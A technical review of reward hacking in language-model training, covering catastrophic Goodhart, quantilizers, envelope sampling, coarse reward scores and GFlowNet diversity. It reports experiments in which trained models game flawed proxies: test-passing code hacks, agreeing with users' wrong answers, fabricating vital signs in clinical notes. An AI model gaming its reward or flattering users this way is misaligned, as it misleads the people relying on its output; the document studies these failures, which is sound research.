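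Such a model almost always produces the base model's ordinary outputs, so its average true reward stays close to the base model's if the true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They extend the proof from distributions of scores to language models that write one token at a time. They prove that such models exist, but stress that what training finds depends on its dynamics. If developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, as some do by adjusting the penalty during training, Kwa and colleagues think failure is likely. Once the average proxy reward is already large, making rare hacks more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary answers does.

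One experiment was deliberately rigged to show this effect. It treated a reward model's score as the true reward, then created a proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. A language model with one billion parameters was trained on the proxy by PPO, with the penalty adjusted to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the answers filled up with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. According to the paper, capping the reward would have prevented this.

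A heavy-tailed reward is worse for a proportional sampler than a bad optimum, because the tilted distribution it targets doesn't exist. That distribution is normalized by Z, the base model's average of exp(βr), which is infinite for every positive β when the reward is heavy-tailed. In practice the number of possible texts is finite, so Z is finite too, but a few extreme texts would dominate it.

The base × r target holds up much better, because it requires only that rewards are never negative and have a finite average. If a base model output's proxy score exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t from 1 upwards, a sampler output's score exceeds t with probability t⁻². Scores above 1,000 then go from one output in a billion to one in a million, and the average score rises from 1.5 to 2.

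This target is also the optimum of a different penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ P(y)^α · Q(y)^(1 − α)

Rényi divergence penalizes making very rare outputs common much more than KL divergence does. In the example with t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is 0.0003 and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, both with artificial heavy tails and with token sequences found by attacking the reward, higher-order Rényi divergences kept proxy and gold reward closer together than KL did.

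At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the link to proportional sampling. For any model P and base model Q,

E_P[r] = Σ ( P / √Q ) · ( r · √Q ) ≤ √( Σ P² / Q ) · √( E_Q[r²] )

The two sides are equal exactly when P is proportional to Q · r. So when E_Q[r²] is finite, no other model with the same order-2 divergence from the base model has a higher average proxy reward than the proportional sampler. Sampling in literal proportion to reward therefore protects against extreme scores in a way that the exponential version does not. It still reproduces errors of ordinary size, such as the 1.1% of hacks in the programming example.

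### Light tails and what reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward grows without limit as the penalty shrinks, provided that the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The tilted distribution weights each output by exp(β(V + X)), which equals exp(βV) · exp(βX). Because V and X are independent, tilting by the proxy changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting by the true reward would. Tilting by the error as well adds KL divergence but doesn't lower the average true reward.

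They find the same split when optimization keeps only outputs whose proxy reward is above a rising threshold. With heavy-tailed, independent errors and a true reward with a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true reward of the remaining outputs falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because a very high proxy reward is more likely to come from one extreme error than from a good answer. In a simulation with up to 65,536 candidates per choice, Best-of-N kept improving the true reward when errors were normally distributed. With errors from a lognormal or Student's t-distribution, the true reward rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried. In five of them, the fall began at around a hundred to a thousand candidates.

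Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed error in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were close to normally distributed. So were the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, a much more realistic base model than random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

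Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the study also searched directly for high-scoring sequences with a method for attacking language models. The best sequence it found would have been a poor exploit, since a model that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The study notes that the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and that light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

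The assumption that errors are independent of true reward is less plausible than the assumption that they are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, which shouldn't happen if both assumptions hold. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are related, although OpenAI's reward models might also have heavier tails than the open ones. They give an example where the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but only mediocre answers have any error. Strong selection then picks mediocre answers with large errors, and the true reward stops growing.

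The programming example breaks independence in the same way, because the hack has the largest error and no true value. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the tails are very light, yet at β = 50 the sampler still hacks 60% of the time. For pass/fail checks and other bounded rewards, base rates and the size of β therefore matter more than tails.

### Spending true labels where the sampler will go

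Developers can usually afford a few true labels, such as expert reviews, and can use them to correct the proxy before they train against it. In the programming example, labelling samples from the base model would be nearly useless, because 1,000 samples would contain no hack 90% of the time. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs to label instead, assuming that training produces exactly the tilted distribution.

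They measure regret, the gap in the regularised objective (with the true reward) between the model trained on the corrected proxy and the model one would get by training on the true reward. They prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var(true reward − corrected proxy)

The variance is taken over the distribution that the labelled outputs come from. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio, over all outputs, of the probability an output can have after training to its probability in the labelling distribution. The maximum is also taken over every tilted distribution on the path between the two models. If the correction misses the hack in the programming example, the hack's probability at β = 50 is about 6,000 times its base probability, so with labels from the base model C is at least 6,000. Even a tiny average error on the labelled outputs then guarantees almost nothing.

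Their solution, envelope sampling, starts with every reward function within a set distance of the current proxy. It samples each output with probability proportional to the highest probability that tilting by any of these rewards would give it. They prove that labelling outputs drawn from this distribution makes the worst-case C as small as possible.

The envelope depends only on the probabilities of the model trained on the uncorrected proxy. So a developer can train that model, draw outputs from it and randomly reject some, with a higher chance of rejecting outputs the model writes frequently. Experts label the remaining outputs, the developer corrects the proxy, and training starts again from the base model. The guarantee holds only if the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the proxy, which the researchers admit developers typically can't verify.

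A simplified model has one good output and K rare, overrated ones, which together have a base probability of ε. Finding all the bad outputs takes on the order of (K/ε) · log K labels with base samples and K · log K with samples from the envelope. No other labelling distribution can do fundamentally better than the envelope.

One of their experiments is close to a direct measurement of an ideal proportional sampler with a flawed reward. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. With two possible outputs, the researchers computed the tilted distribution exactly, so training error played no part. A second copy of the model served as the judge, with instructions to reward agreement with the user. The untilted model was wrong 3.1% of the time. These are its error rates after tilting,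 with and without 64 labels:

| β | Uncorrected judge | Labels from base model | Labels from envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

The first column follows the same pattern as the programming example. The odds of a wrong answer grow roughly as e^(0.7β), as they would if the judge scored wrong answers about 0.7 points higher than right ones. Even at β = 1, the sampler is wrong twice as often as the base model. With 256 labels at β = 4, the error was still 33.5% when the labels came from the base model and 2.1% when they came from the envelope. The judge's flaw was deliberately built in, so the figures show how a known error affects the sampler but don't measure how common such errors are.

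The other experiment used ordinary training. A model with four billion parameters wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' visits, and a larger model, the judge, scored them for completeness. The judge gave full marks to a note with a made-up blood pressure and heart rate, though the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, stood in for the true reward. For each method, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the researchers then trained the small model by DPO.

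After 32 training steps, correcting the judge on base samples and correcting it on envelope samples worked equally well. After 128 steps, 19.8% of the notes from the model trained with the base-sample correction contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 1.0% with envelope samples and 1.6% before training. Reference quality was 0.563 with base samples, 0.658 with envelope samples, and 0.651 for the untrained model. The study has only three runs per method, and the interval for the 19.8% figure is 4.7% to 42.2%. DPO also only approximates the tilted distribution.

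A simpler method, labeling samples from the model trained on the uncorrected proxy without rejecting any, did about as well in both experiments. On the clinical notes it left one severe fabrication in 192 notes after 64 steps, compared with four for the envelope and 29 for base samples. The envelope did clearly better in simulations where the proxy overrated several outputs by different amounts. There, the model trained on the proxy mostly wrote the most overrated output, so its samples didn't reveal the others. Rejection can be extremely slow at high β, taking up to 10^45 draws per accepted sample in the simulations. The researchers propose training a model to sample from the envelope directly, but they have demonstrated this only in settings small enough to list every output.

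## Does the quantilizer's safety guarantee carry over?

Calculating the hack rates in the programming example requires knowing which outputs are hacks and how often the base model writes them. Developers usually know neither, so they would want a limit on the damage that holds whichever outputs the reward scores wrongly. Jessica Taylor proved such a limit for the quantilizer, which samples from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution. Her proof also works for a proportional sampler whose target includes the base model, with a number computed from the sampler's weights in place of q. The limit is weak when that number is tiny, as it often is, or when the base model itself is likely to do damage.

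### Taylor's two theorems

Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, and presented it at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. A 0.1-quantilizer (q = 0.1) ranks these actions by proxy reward, discards the lower 90% and samples the rest in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 it is the same as the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to what the base distribution can produce.

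The first theorem concerns a hidden cost c(y), which stands for any harm that the proxy reward leaves out and is never negative. A quantilizer Q keeps a fraction q of the base distribution and scales it up by 1/q, so Q(y) ≤ base(y)/q for every output. Multiplying by the cost and adding up gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ base(y) · c(y) = (1/q) · E_base[c]

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The proof assumes only that the cost is never negative, so the developer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which outputs cause it.

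According to the second theorem, a quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward of any policy whose cost stays within 1/q times the base distribution's for every possible cost. If a policy multiplied some output's probability by more than 1/q, it would break this limit when all the cost lay on that output. So a policy within the limit can't raise any output's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer collects the most reward possible under that cap because it starts with the best-scoring output and raises each output's probability to the cap in turn, until the probabilities add up to one.

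In the programming example, a quantilizer with q = 1.01% keeps exactly the genuine solutions and the hacks. It writes hacks 0.99% of the time and genuine solutions 99.0% of the time, which is more often than the tilted distribution writes genuine solutions at any β.

### The matching bound for a proportional sampler

Write the sampler's target as p(y) = base(y) · w(y) / Z, where the weight w(y) is r(y) or exp(βr(y)). The sampler multiplies the base probability of output y by w(y)/Z. If w_max is the largest weight, no output's probability rises by more than w_max/Z, and Taylor's first proof goes through unchanged:

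E_p[c] ≤ (w_max / Z) · E_base[c]

So Z/w_max corresponds to q. A quantilizer is the special case where the weight is 1 on the top fraction q and 0 elsewhere, which gives Z = q and w_max = 1.

A developer can sample from the target without any training by drawing an output from the base model, keeping it with probability w(y)/w_max, and otherwise drawing again. This effective q is also the average fraction of drafts kept, Z/w_max.

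In the programming example, the hacks get the largest weight. The table compares the sampler with a quantilizer whose q equals the sampler's effective q, so both have the same worst-case limit.

| β | Largest factor | Effective q | Genuine, sampler | Genuine, quantilizer | Hacks, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 | 1.28% | 47.3% | 77.9% | 0.78% |
| 10 | 260 | 0.38% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 2.6% |
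| 20 | 690 | 0.15% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 6,000 | 0.017% | 40.3% | 40.3% | 59.7% |

The factor can't go above 10,000, because the base model already writes hacks once in 10,000 attempts. Both systems reach the limit exactly here, because only the highest-reward outputs have any cost. At β = 5, the quantilizer produces many more genuine solutions at the same hack rate, as the second theorem implies. By β = 20, almost no ordinary programs remain, and the two systems coincide.

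The tilted distribution does better on a different measure, KL divergence from the base model. At β = 5 its divergence is 1.5, while the matching quantilizer's is 3.1 if the quantilizer fills its remaining places evenly from the ordinary programs. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which probabilities rise, whereas the quantilizer limits the largest factor. The average can be small even when the probability of a rare output rises by an enormous factor, which is how the models that Kwa and colleagues constructed produce extreme exploits while keeping a low KL divergence.

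A developer who wants the limit before training can't use the example's numbers and needs a bound that holds whatever the base model produces. For rewards between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so the factor is at most e^β, which is 148 at β = 5, 22,000 at β = 10 and 485 million at β = 20. To guarantee a factor of at most 100, β must be below 4.6, and many published KL penalties correspond to much larger values. If the reward has no maximum, the factor is unbounded too, including for the base × r target. In the heavy-tailed example, where the average score was 1.5, that target multiplies the probability of an output scoring s by s/1.5.

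The limit also assumes an exact sampler. A trained model might put too much probability on a rare output, and the average loss would barely change. Collapse is worse, because a model that always writes the same text y has multiplied that text's probability by 1/base(y), which is enormous for an answer of a few hundred tokens.

A LessWrong post, *when to use quantilization*, considers agents that pick the single action with the best mixture of reward and typicality under the base distribution. These agents look cautious, but the hidden loss of the action they pick can be unlimited. With the mixture r(y) + (1/β) · log base(y) at β = 1, such an agent always gives answer C in the four-answer example. The KL penalty contains one more term, −(1/β) · log p(y), which penalizes concentrating on one output, so the optimum under the KL penalty is the tilted distribution and not a single answer.

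### Without the base model in the target

A sampler that follows the reward alone has no such limit. It multiplies the base model's probability of output y by R(y) / (Z · base(y)), which grows without limit as base(y) shrinks. In the four-answer example, this sampler answers D 40% of the time whether the base model's probability of D is 5% or one in a billion, so the factor is 8 in the first case and 400 million in the second.

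Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the true reward has no lower limit at all for a policy that sometimes takes an action the base distribution never takes. The base distribution's average cost carries no information about such an action. Language models give every text some probability, so the factor stays finite for text, but it doesn't stay small. (Hu and colleagues' target for chains of reasoning does contain the base model, so the limit applies to it.)

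*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a guarantee without a trusted distribution by counting states. In some states, called corrupt, the reported reward is false. The agent chooses at random among all states whose reported reward is above a threshold. If 100 states have a reported reward of at least 0.9 and five of them are corrupt, the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 95/100, or about 0.86, ignoring the time the agent spends travelling between states. The guarantee depends on corrupt states being a small minority of the high-scoring ones, which is a poor assumption for text because an exploit often has far more variants than a good answer.

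### Hidden gains as well as hidden losses

Taylor's limit assumes that the proxy reward never understates the true reward. Carey splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part, which can be positive or negative, and supposes that the hidden part averages at least −k over the base distribution. If it is never positive, then

average true reward of the quantilizer ≥ its average proxy reward − k/q

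If the hidden part can be as high as g, the guarantee worsens by a further (1 − q) · g / q. Suppose 99% of the base distribution's actions have a hidden gain of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden loss of 99. These average to zero, so k is zero. But a 0.01-quantilizer whose proxy ranks the harmful 1% highest loses 99 on every action. The proof needs only a cap on the factor by which sampling multiplies an action's probability, so the same formula holds for a proportional sampler with Z/w_max in place of q.

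Carey also proves results under other assumptions. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, the better of copying the base distribution and maximizing the proxy has a stronger guarantee than any quantilizer between them. If neither losses nor gains have a limit, only copying has a guarantee. MIRI lists the same weakness for situations where ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly.

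A test suite can score a solution too high or too low. In the programming example, the hack's true value is 1.0 below its score, and the genuine solution's true value is 0.1 above its score because one test is faulty. Even this small gain makes the guarantee useless, because with g = 0.1 and q = 1.01% the extra term is about 9.8, while true rewards in the example range only from 0 to 1. An agent that makes business decisions or runs experiments could have much larger hidden gains and losses, which would weaken the guarantee further.

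### Is a language model a trusted base?

The limit is a multiple of the base model's own expected harm, so it is useful only if the base model can be trusted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the problem of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error. It also warns that raising the acceptable risk level seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

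The programming example has such a parameter, q. Hacks make up 1% of the quantilizer's outputs at q = 1.01%, 10% at q = 0.1%, and all of them at q = 0.01%. Its average proxy reward rises from 0.90 to 0.91 to 1.00 over the same range, so the score doesn't reveal the increase in hacking. No value of q helps on the harder task from the previous section, where the base model hacks a hundred times as often as it solves the problem. For example, a quantilizer with q = 1% hacks 1% of the time and solves the problem 0.01% of the time.

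*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the natural candidate for a base distribution as a language model prompted with a description of a good person attempting the task. But the model may imitate someone who only believes they are good. Selecting the best of many samples makes this worse, because that sample may come from an unusually capable and dangerous character, or from an imitation of a deceptive AI posing as a helpful scientist. The essay concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful.

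The essay also argues that quantilizing takes many samples for the amount of selection it provides. Choosing from the top 1% takes about 100 samples and provides log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits of selection. A reply to the essay objects that quantilizers were meant to be safer than maximizers, and that nobody proposed them as a way to make generative models safer. It also argues that the trade-off from filtering matters less than the danger that the training data weren't safe.

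Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, object to the base model on different grounds. Even if the people who wrote the training data are entirely trustworthy, the base model only predicts them. Training on their text makes KL(people ‖ base model) small, which ensures that the model gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but not that it rules out what they never do. Suppose no trusted person would take some harmful action, and the model gives it a probability of 0.5% but otherwise matches them. KL(people ‖ base model) is then only 0.005, yet a sampler with a factor of 78 could take the action 39% of the time.

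They prove that this is a systematic problem for an idealized predictor, one that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any explanation of how the trusted people behave, and an event E that has never happened so far. Construct a second explanation that agrees with the first until E happens and from then on pursues the proxy reward almost perfectly.
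2. The second explanation needs a longer program. The extra length, Δ bits, covers a description of the reward, a description of E, a search procedure and one further number that the search needs.
3. The predictor therefore gives the second explanation at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Because E has never happened, the data can't tell the two apart, and this ratio doesn't change as the predictor learns.
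4. Once E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ or so of the predictor's belief is that people will now maximize the proxy reward.

A policy that nearly maximizes the reward after E then has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits from the base model, however well the people behaved. Its probabilities exceed the base model's by a factor of at most about 2^Δ, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−Δ could reach it too. Since the tilted distribution earns the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence, a sampler that uses it and moves Δ bits from the base model earns at least as much as this policy. If near-maximal reward means disaster, as Cohen and colleagues argue it may for very capable agents, a sampler allowed this much divergence offers no protection.

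More training data barely helps, because it only makes events that have never happened harder to describe, and the length of the shortest description of such an event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

How much this matters for today's models is uncertain. Δ could be hundreds of bits or more, while capping the factor at 100 allows only 6.6 bits. Real networks are also not ideal predictors. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model against the open model Mixtral 8x7B as its base. They found that Mixtral seldom gave simple behaviours very low probability, and the fine-tuned model exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that current systems are too weak to show the exact failure the theory describes.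 The experiment also does not settle whether policies with near-maximal reward are simple to describe, which is a step in the argument.

The proposed remedy keeps the penalty but replaces the base model with an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of giving some probability to every behaviour it can't rule out. In theory this restores the protection, but the imitator would take too much computation to run, and nobody has tested an approximation as a base for reward training. Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance would be worse. Under total variation distance, for example, a policy can move 1% of its probability to an action that the trusted person would never take, and this adds only about 0.01 to the distance.

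### Factors multiply over many steps

MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan consists of five unusual choices in a row, and the base model makes each of them 1% of the time, so it completes the plan once in 10 billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole sequences raises this to at most one in a billion. If the system instead quantilizes each choice separately, every unusual choice can become ten times as likely, and the whole plan 100,000 times as likely. With q = 1% for each choice, the system might carry out the plan every time.

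For a language model, a step can be as small as a single token. If each token's probability could rise by 10%, a text of 500 tokens could become 5 × 10²⁰ times as likely. The tilted distribution avoids this because it assigns one weight to the whole text. The same holds for an agent that receives a single score at the end of a long task. If the score is between 0 and 1, any sequence of actions becomes at most e^β times as likely, however many steps the task takes. If the agent instead receives a reward at every step and the rewards are summed, the limit grows exponentially with the number of steps, because the rewards add up in the exponent.

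Separate harms are less of a problem. When 100 programs each do their own damage, the expected number of hacks rises from 0.01 for the base model to 0.78 at β = 5, the same factor by which the hack rate in each program rises. The multiplied limit matters when harm comes from a combination of outputs. Cohen and colleagues therefore measure KL divergence over an agent's whole lifetime, which is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A divergence of 0.5 per answer, the level Kwa and colleagues used in their rigged experiment, adds up to more than 100 bits within a few hundred answers.

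### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, each with a proxy reward that differs from the true one. In a version of *Mountain Car*, the true reward is higher the sooner the car finishes, and the proxy is how far right the car is. In *Hopper*, the true reward is how far and how long a simulated walker moves, and the proxy is how far it leans forward. In *Video Pinball*, the proxy is the game score, and the true reward is that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known way to score points indefinitely.

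Carey used recorded human play as the base distribution, with 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the fraction q of games with the highest proxy reward, with q set to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the games and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

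The maximizer gamed the proxy in all three games. It kept the car on the right-hand hill without finishing in Mountain Car, made the walker lean over and fall in Hopper, and trapped the pinball in Video Pinball. Its true reward was low each time, and the quantilizers did better. However, only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds in full only for Hopper.

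The theory had predicted the best result in Video Pinball, the only game where the hidden part of the reward is never positive. But the guarantee only limits how bad a quantilizer can be. A quantilizer beats imitation only if the proxy picks out the better games in the base distribution. It does in Hopper, because people who leaned further forward also tended to play better. The amount of data probably mattered too, since the top 1% is about 38 games in Hopper and only four in Video Pinball. Carey points out that a network trained on such samples only approximates a true quantilizer, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it. Carey did not test language models or sampling in proportion to reward.

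### Coarser scores

A comment under *when to use quantilization* asks whether the idea amounts to replacing scores with pass/fail grades. Pass/fail grades do nearly turn the tilted distribution into a quantilizer. If the programming proxy counted every score above 0.85 as a pass, genuine solutions and hacks would have the same reward. The base model produces one or the other 1.01% of the time, so as β grows, the sampler would approach the quantilizer with q = 1.01%. It would never make an output more than about 99 times as likely as it is under the base model, and hacks would never exceed 1% of its output, compared with 60% at β = 50 under the original scores.

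Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, propose coarser scores for a related reason, although they don't discuss quantilizers. They found that popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, which they call oversensitivity. One model they tested, Skywork V1, ranked good answers above bad ones 99% of the time but treated equally good answers as equal only 42% of the time. A language model can learn to exploit these score differences during training, even though they contain no useful information.

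The method estimates how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times, each time with a small random part of its network switched off. It groups answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other, then replaces each score with its group's rank. An exploit with an enormous score ends up only one rank above the next group, so extreme scores lose most of their influence.

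One controlled test used reward models trained on pairs of answers. Most pairs rewarded following instructions, but 10% or 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A language model trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions and then worse, and with 20% hedging pairs it ended up hedging excessively. Coarser scores allowed some extra hedging but preserved performance on the instructions. Clipping extreme scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

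Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO on four existing reward models, using KL penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.05. They tested each trained model on two sets of mathematics problems and one of instructions. Coarser scores did better than raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they count the other 14 as no different. One of those 14 looks worrying. With the Skywork V2 reward model and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on a mathematics test was 33.4% with coarse scores and 51.6% with raw ones, with a standard deviation of 28 points over three runs.

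The instruction test allows a comparison with a stronger penalty, that is, a lower β. The untrained model scored 77.5%:

| Reward model | Raw, weight 0.01 | Coarse, weight 0.01 | Raw, weight 0.05 | Coarse, weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 43.5% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 69.1% |
| ArmoRM | 53.0% | 77.8% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

With GRM, the stronger penalty helped slightly more than the coarser scores, but every version did worse than the untrained model. With ArmoRM, most of the improvement came from the coarser scores. GRPO compares answers within small groups, and the method ranks each group afresh, so the trained model isn't an exact quantilizer with a fixed top fraction.

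Coarse scores can protect against a hack only when good answers fall in the same group as the hack. If the reward model scores the hack far above every good answer, the hack is alone in the top group, and sampling with a large β still favours it.

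## Does spreading samples over many answers protect against a wrong reward?

The protection described so far comes from the base model and a small β. GFlowNet researchers usually credit diversity instead, because a sampler that spreads its probability over many good answers doesn't depend on any single score being right. Diversity works well when something more reliable than the proxy reward checks the answers afterwards. Without that check, it makes hacks rarer but doesn't show which answers are hacks.

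### Batches that go on to a better test

Bengio and colleagues intended their molecules to be tested later, and variety makes it more likely that such a test finds one that works. Suppose the proxy is wrong about half of all families of similar molecules, and that an error about a family affects every member. Ten molecules from one family all fail 50% of the time, whereas ten from different families all fail once in 1,024 batches. On average five of the ten work in both cases, so a chemist who picked one molecule without testing it would do no better with the varied batch.

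The paper's best-known diversity figures don't test this argument, because they don't show how many molecules the proxy overrated. They cover the 1,000 molecules from each method with the highest proxy scores. The average similarity among those molecules (0 for nothing in common, 1 for identical) was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.62 for PPO and 0.59 for MARS, an older sampling method.

A second set of experiments did check the generated molecules, using AutoDock, a program that simulates how well a molecule binds to a protein. The proxy started with 2,000 molecules scored by AutoDock. In each round the generator proposed 200 more, AutoDock scored them, and the proxy learned from the results. The GFlowNet consistently found better molecules than MARS or random choice. This comparison doesn't include a method that maximizes reward, because PPO's training diverged and MARS would eventually converge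 to the same distribution as the GFlowNet. PPO did run on a toy problem, a search for high-reward points on a four-dimensional grid, where the GFlowNet found better points faster.

### Schedules tested on a second model

Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, tested more directly whether diversity helps against errors in the proxy. Their task was to assign the operations of a computer program to four identical devices so that the program finishes as early as possible. The score is the speedup over a single device, which can't exceed 4. Their proxy estimates the speedup quickly by assuming that every operation's running time is known exactly and that data moves between devices instantly.

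The GFlowNet drew 1,000 schedules. The researchers kept the 100 with the best proxy scores, ran those on a more realistic target and picked the one that did best there. They used three simulated targets in place of real hardware. One had different running times from the proxy, one had limited bandwidth between devices, and one had long delays before each transfer. Schedules with similarly high proxy scores could differ by a factor of two on a target.

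PPO went through the same selection, and a genetic algorithm supplied the 100 best schedules of its final population. A standard scheduling heuristic supplied only one schedule. These are the average speedups on a program with about 78 operations:

| Method | Proxy | Different running times | Limited bandwidth | Long delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 3.23 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.22 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
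| PPO | 3.28 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| GFlowNet | 3.21 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.11 |

PPO had the best proxy score and the GFlowNet the worst, but the GFlowNet did best on the two targets where moving data takes time. When only the running times were wrong, PPO and the GFlowNet did equally well. PPO's results also varied a great deal between runs. With limited bandwidth, some PPO runs did well and others badly, with a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 0.03 for the GFlowNet.

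The sampler strongly favored high-scoring schedules. Its weights were exp(βr) with β = 200 and no base model, so a schedule with a speedup 0.05 higher was about 22,000 times as likely to be sampled. With weights equal to the speedup, finding good schedules took a prohibitive number of samples. The samples still varied because many different schedules score almost equally well.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on programs the model had not seen in training. The GFlowNet again beat the genetic algorithm on all three targets, for example by 1.73 to 1.55 with limited bandwidth. PPO failed to converge, and its schedules were more varied than the genetic algorithm's but worse on every target. They conclude that diversity alone is not enough. The same caution applies to the diversity scores that researchers report for reasoning models.

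The tables give no result for a schedule drawn at random and used without the target check, which is closer to what a chatbot user receives. In the programming example from earlier sections, 60% of the tilted distribution's outputs at β = 50 are hacks and the rest are genuine solutions. If an expert who can recognise hacks reviews ten drafts, at least one will be genuine 99.4% of the time, whereas a maximizer would produce ten hacks. Without the expert, the sampler's user gets a hack 60% of the time. The check also has to be practical for ten drafts but impractical for training, since otherwise developers could use it as the reward.

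### What the robustness theorem covers

Hu and colleagues cited a theorem about maximum-entropy reinforcement learning to explain their arithmetic result, without assuming a later check. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves the theorem, which concerns a model trained on one reward, r, and judged on another, r̃, that an adversary picks from a set of alternatives.

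Treat a whole answer as a single action. The maximum-entropy objective is then

J(p) = E_p[r(y)] + (1/β) · entropy(p)

and the adversary may choose any r̃ that satisfies

Σ exp( β · (r(y) − r̃(y)) ) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all possible answers. According to the theorem, the lowest average of r̃ that the adversary can force on a model p is exactly J(p). For a single action the proof is short:

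1. Write q(y) for exp(β(r(y) − r̃(y))). The condition says that the values of q add up to at most 1, and r̃(y) equals r(y) − (1/β) · log q(y).
2. The model's average of r̃ is therefore E_p[r] − (1/β) · Σ p(y) · log q(y).
3. For any such q, −Σ p(y) · log q(y) is at least the entropy of p, and the two are equal when q = p. The lowest possible average is then E_p[r] + (1/β) · entropy(p), which is J(p).

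So a model that maximizes J also maximizes its worst-case reward over this set. But no value of q can exceed 1, so r̃(y) is at least r(y) for every answer. The theorem therefore covers only errors where the training reward was too low, and not reward hacking, which exploits scores that are too high.

In the four-answer example, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, β = 1 and no base model, the best model under J answers D 64% of the time, and its guaranteed average is 4.44. One true reward inside the set gives all four answers 4.44, which means the proxy underrated every one of them. If D is a hack whose true reward is 0, its term alone is e⁴, or about 55, which exceeds the limit of 1. Even the original reward fails the condition, because the four unchanged answers contribute 1 each, for a total of 4. Eysenbach and Levine say that the method isn't robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

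The main statement of the theorem is looser because it lets rewards fall by an allowance ε, whose size it doesn't fix. This replaces the 1 in the condition above with e^(βε) and lowers the guaranteed average by ε. Including the case where D is worth 0 requires an ε of 4.05, which leaves a guarantee of 0.39. The model's true average in that case is 0.92, less than the 1.5 it would get by choosing among the four answers at random.

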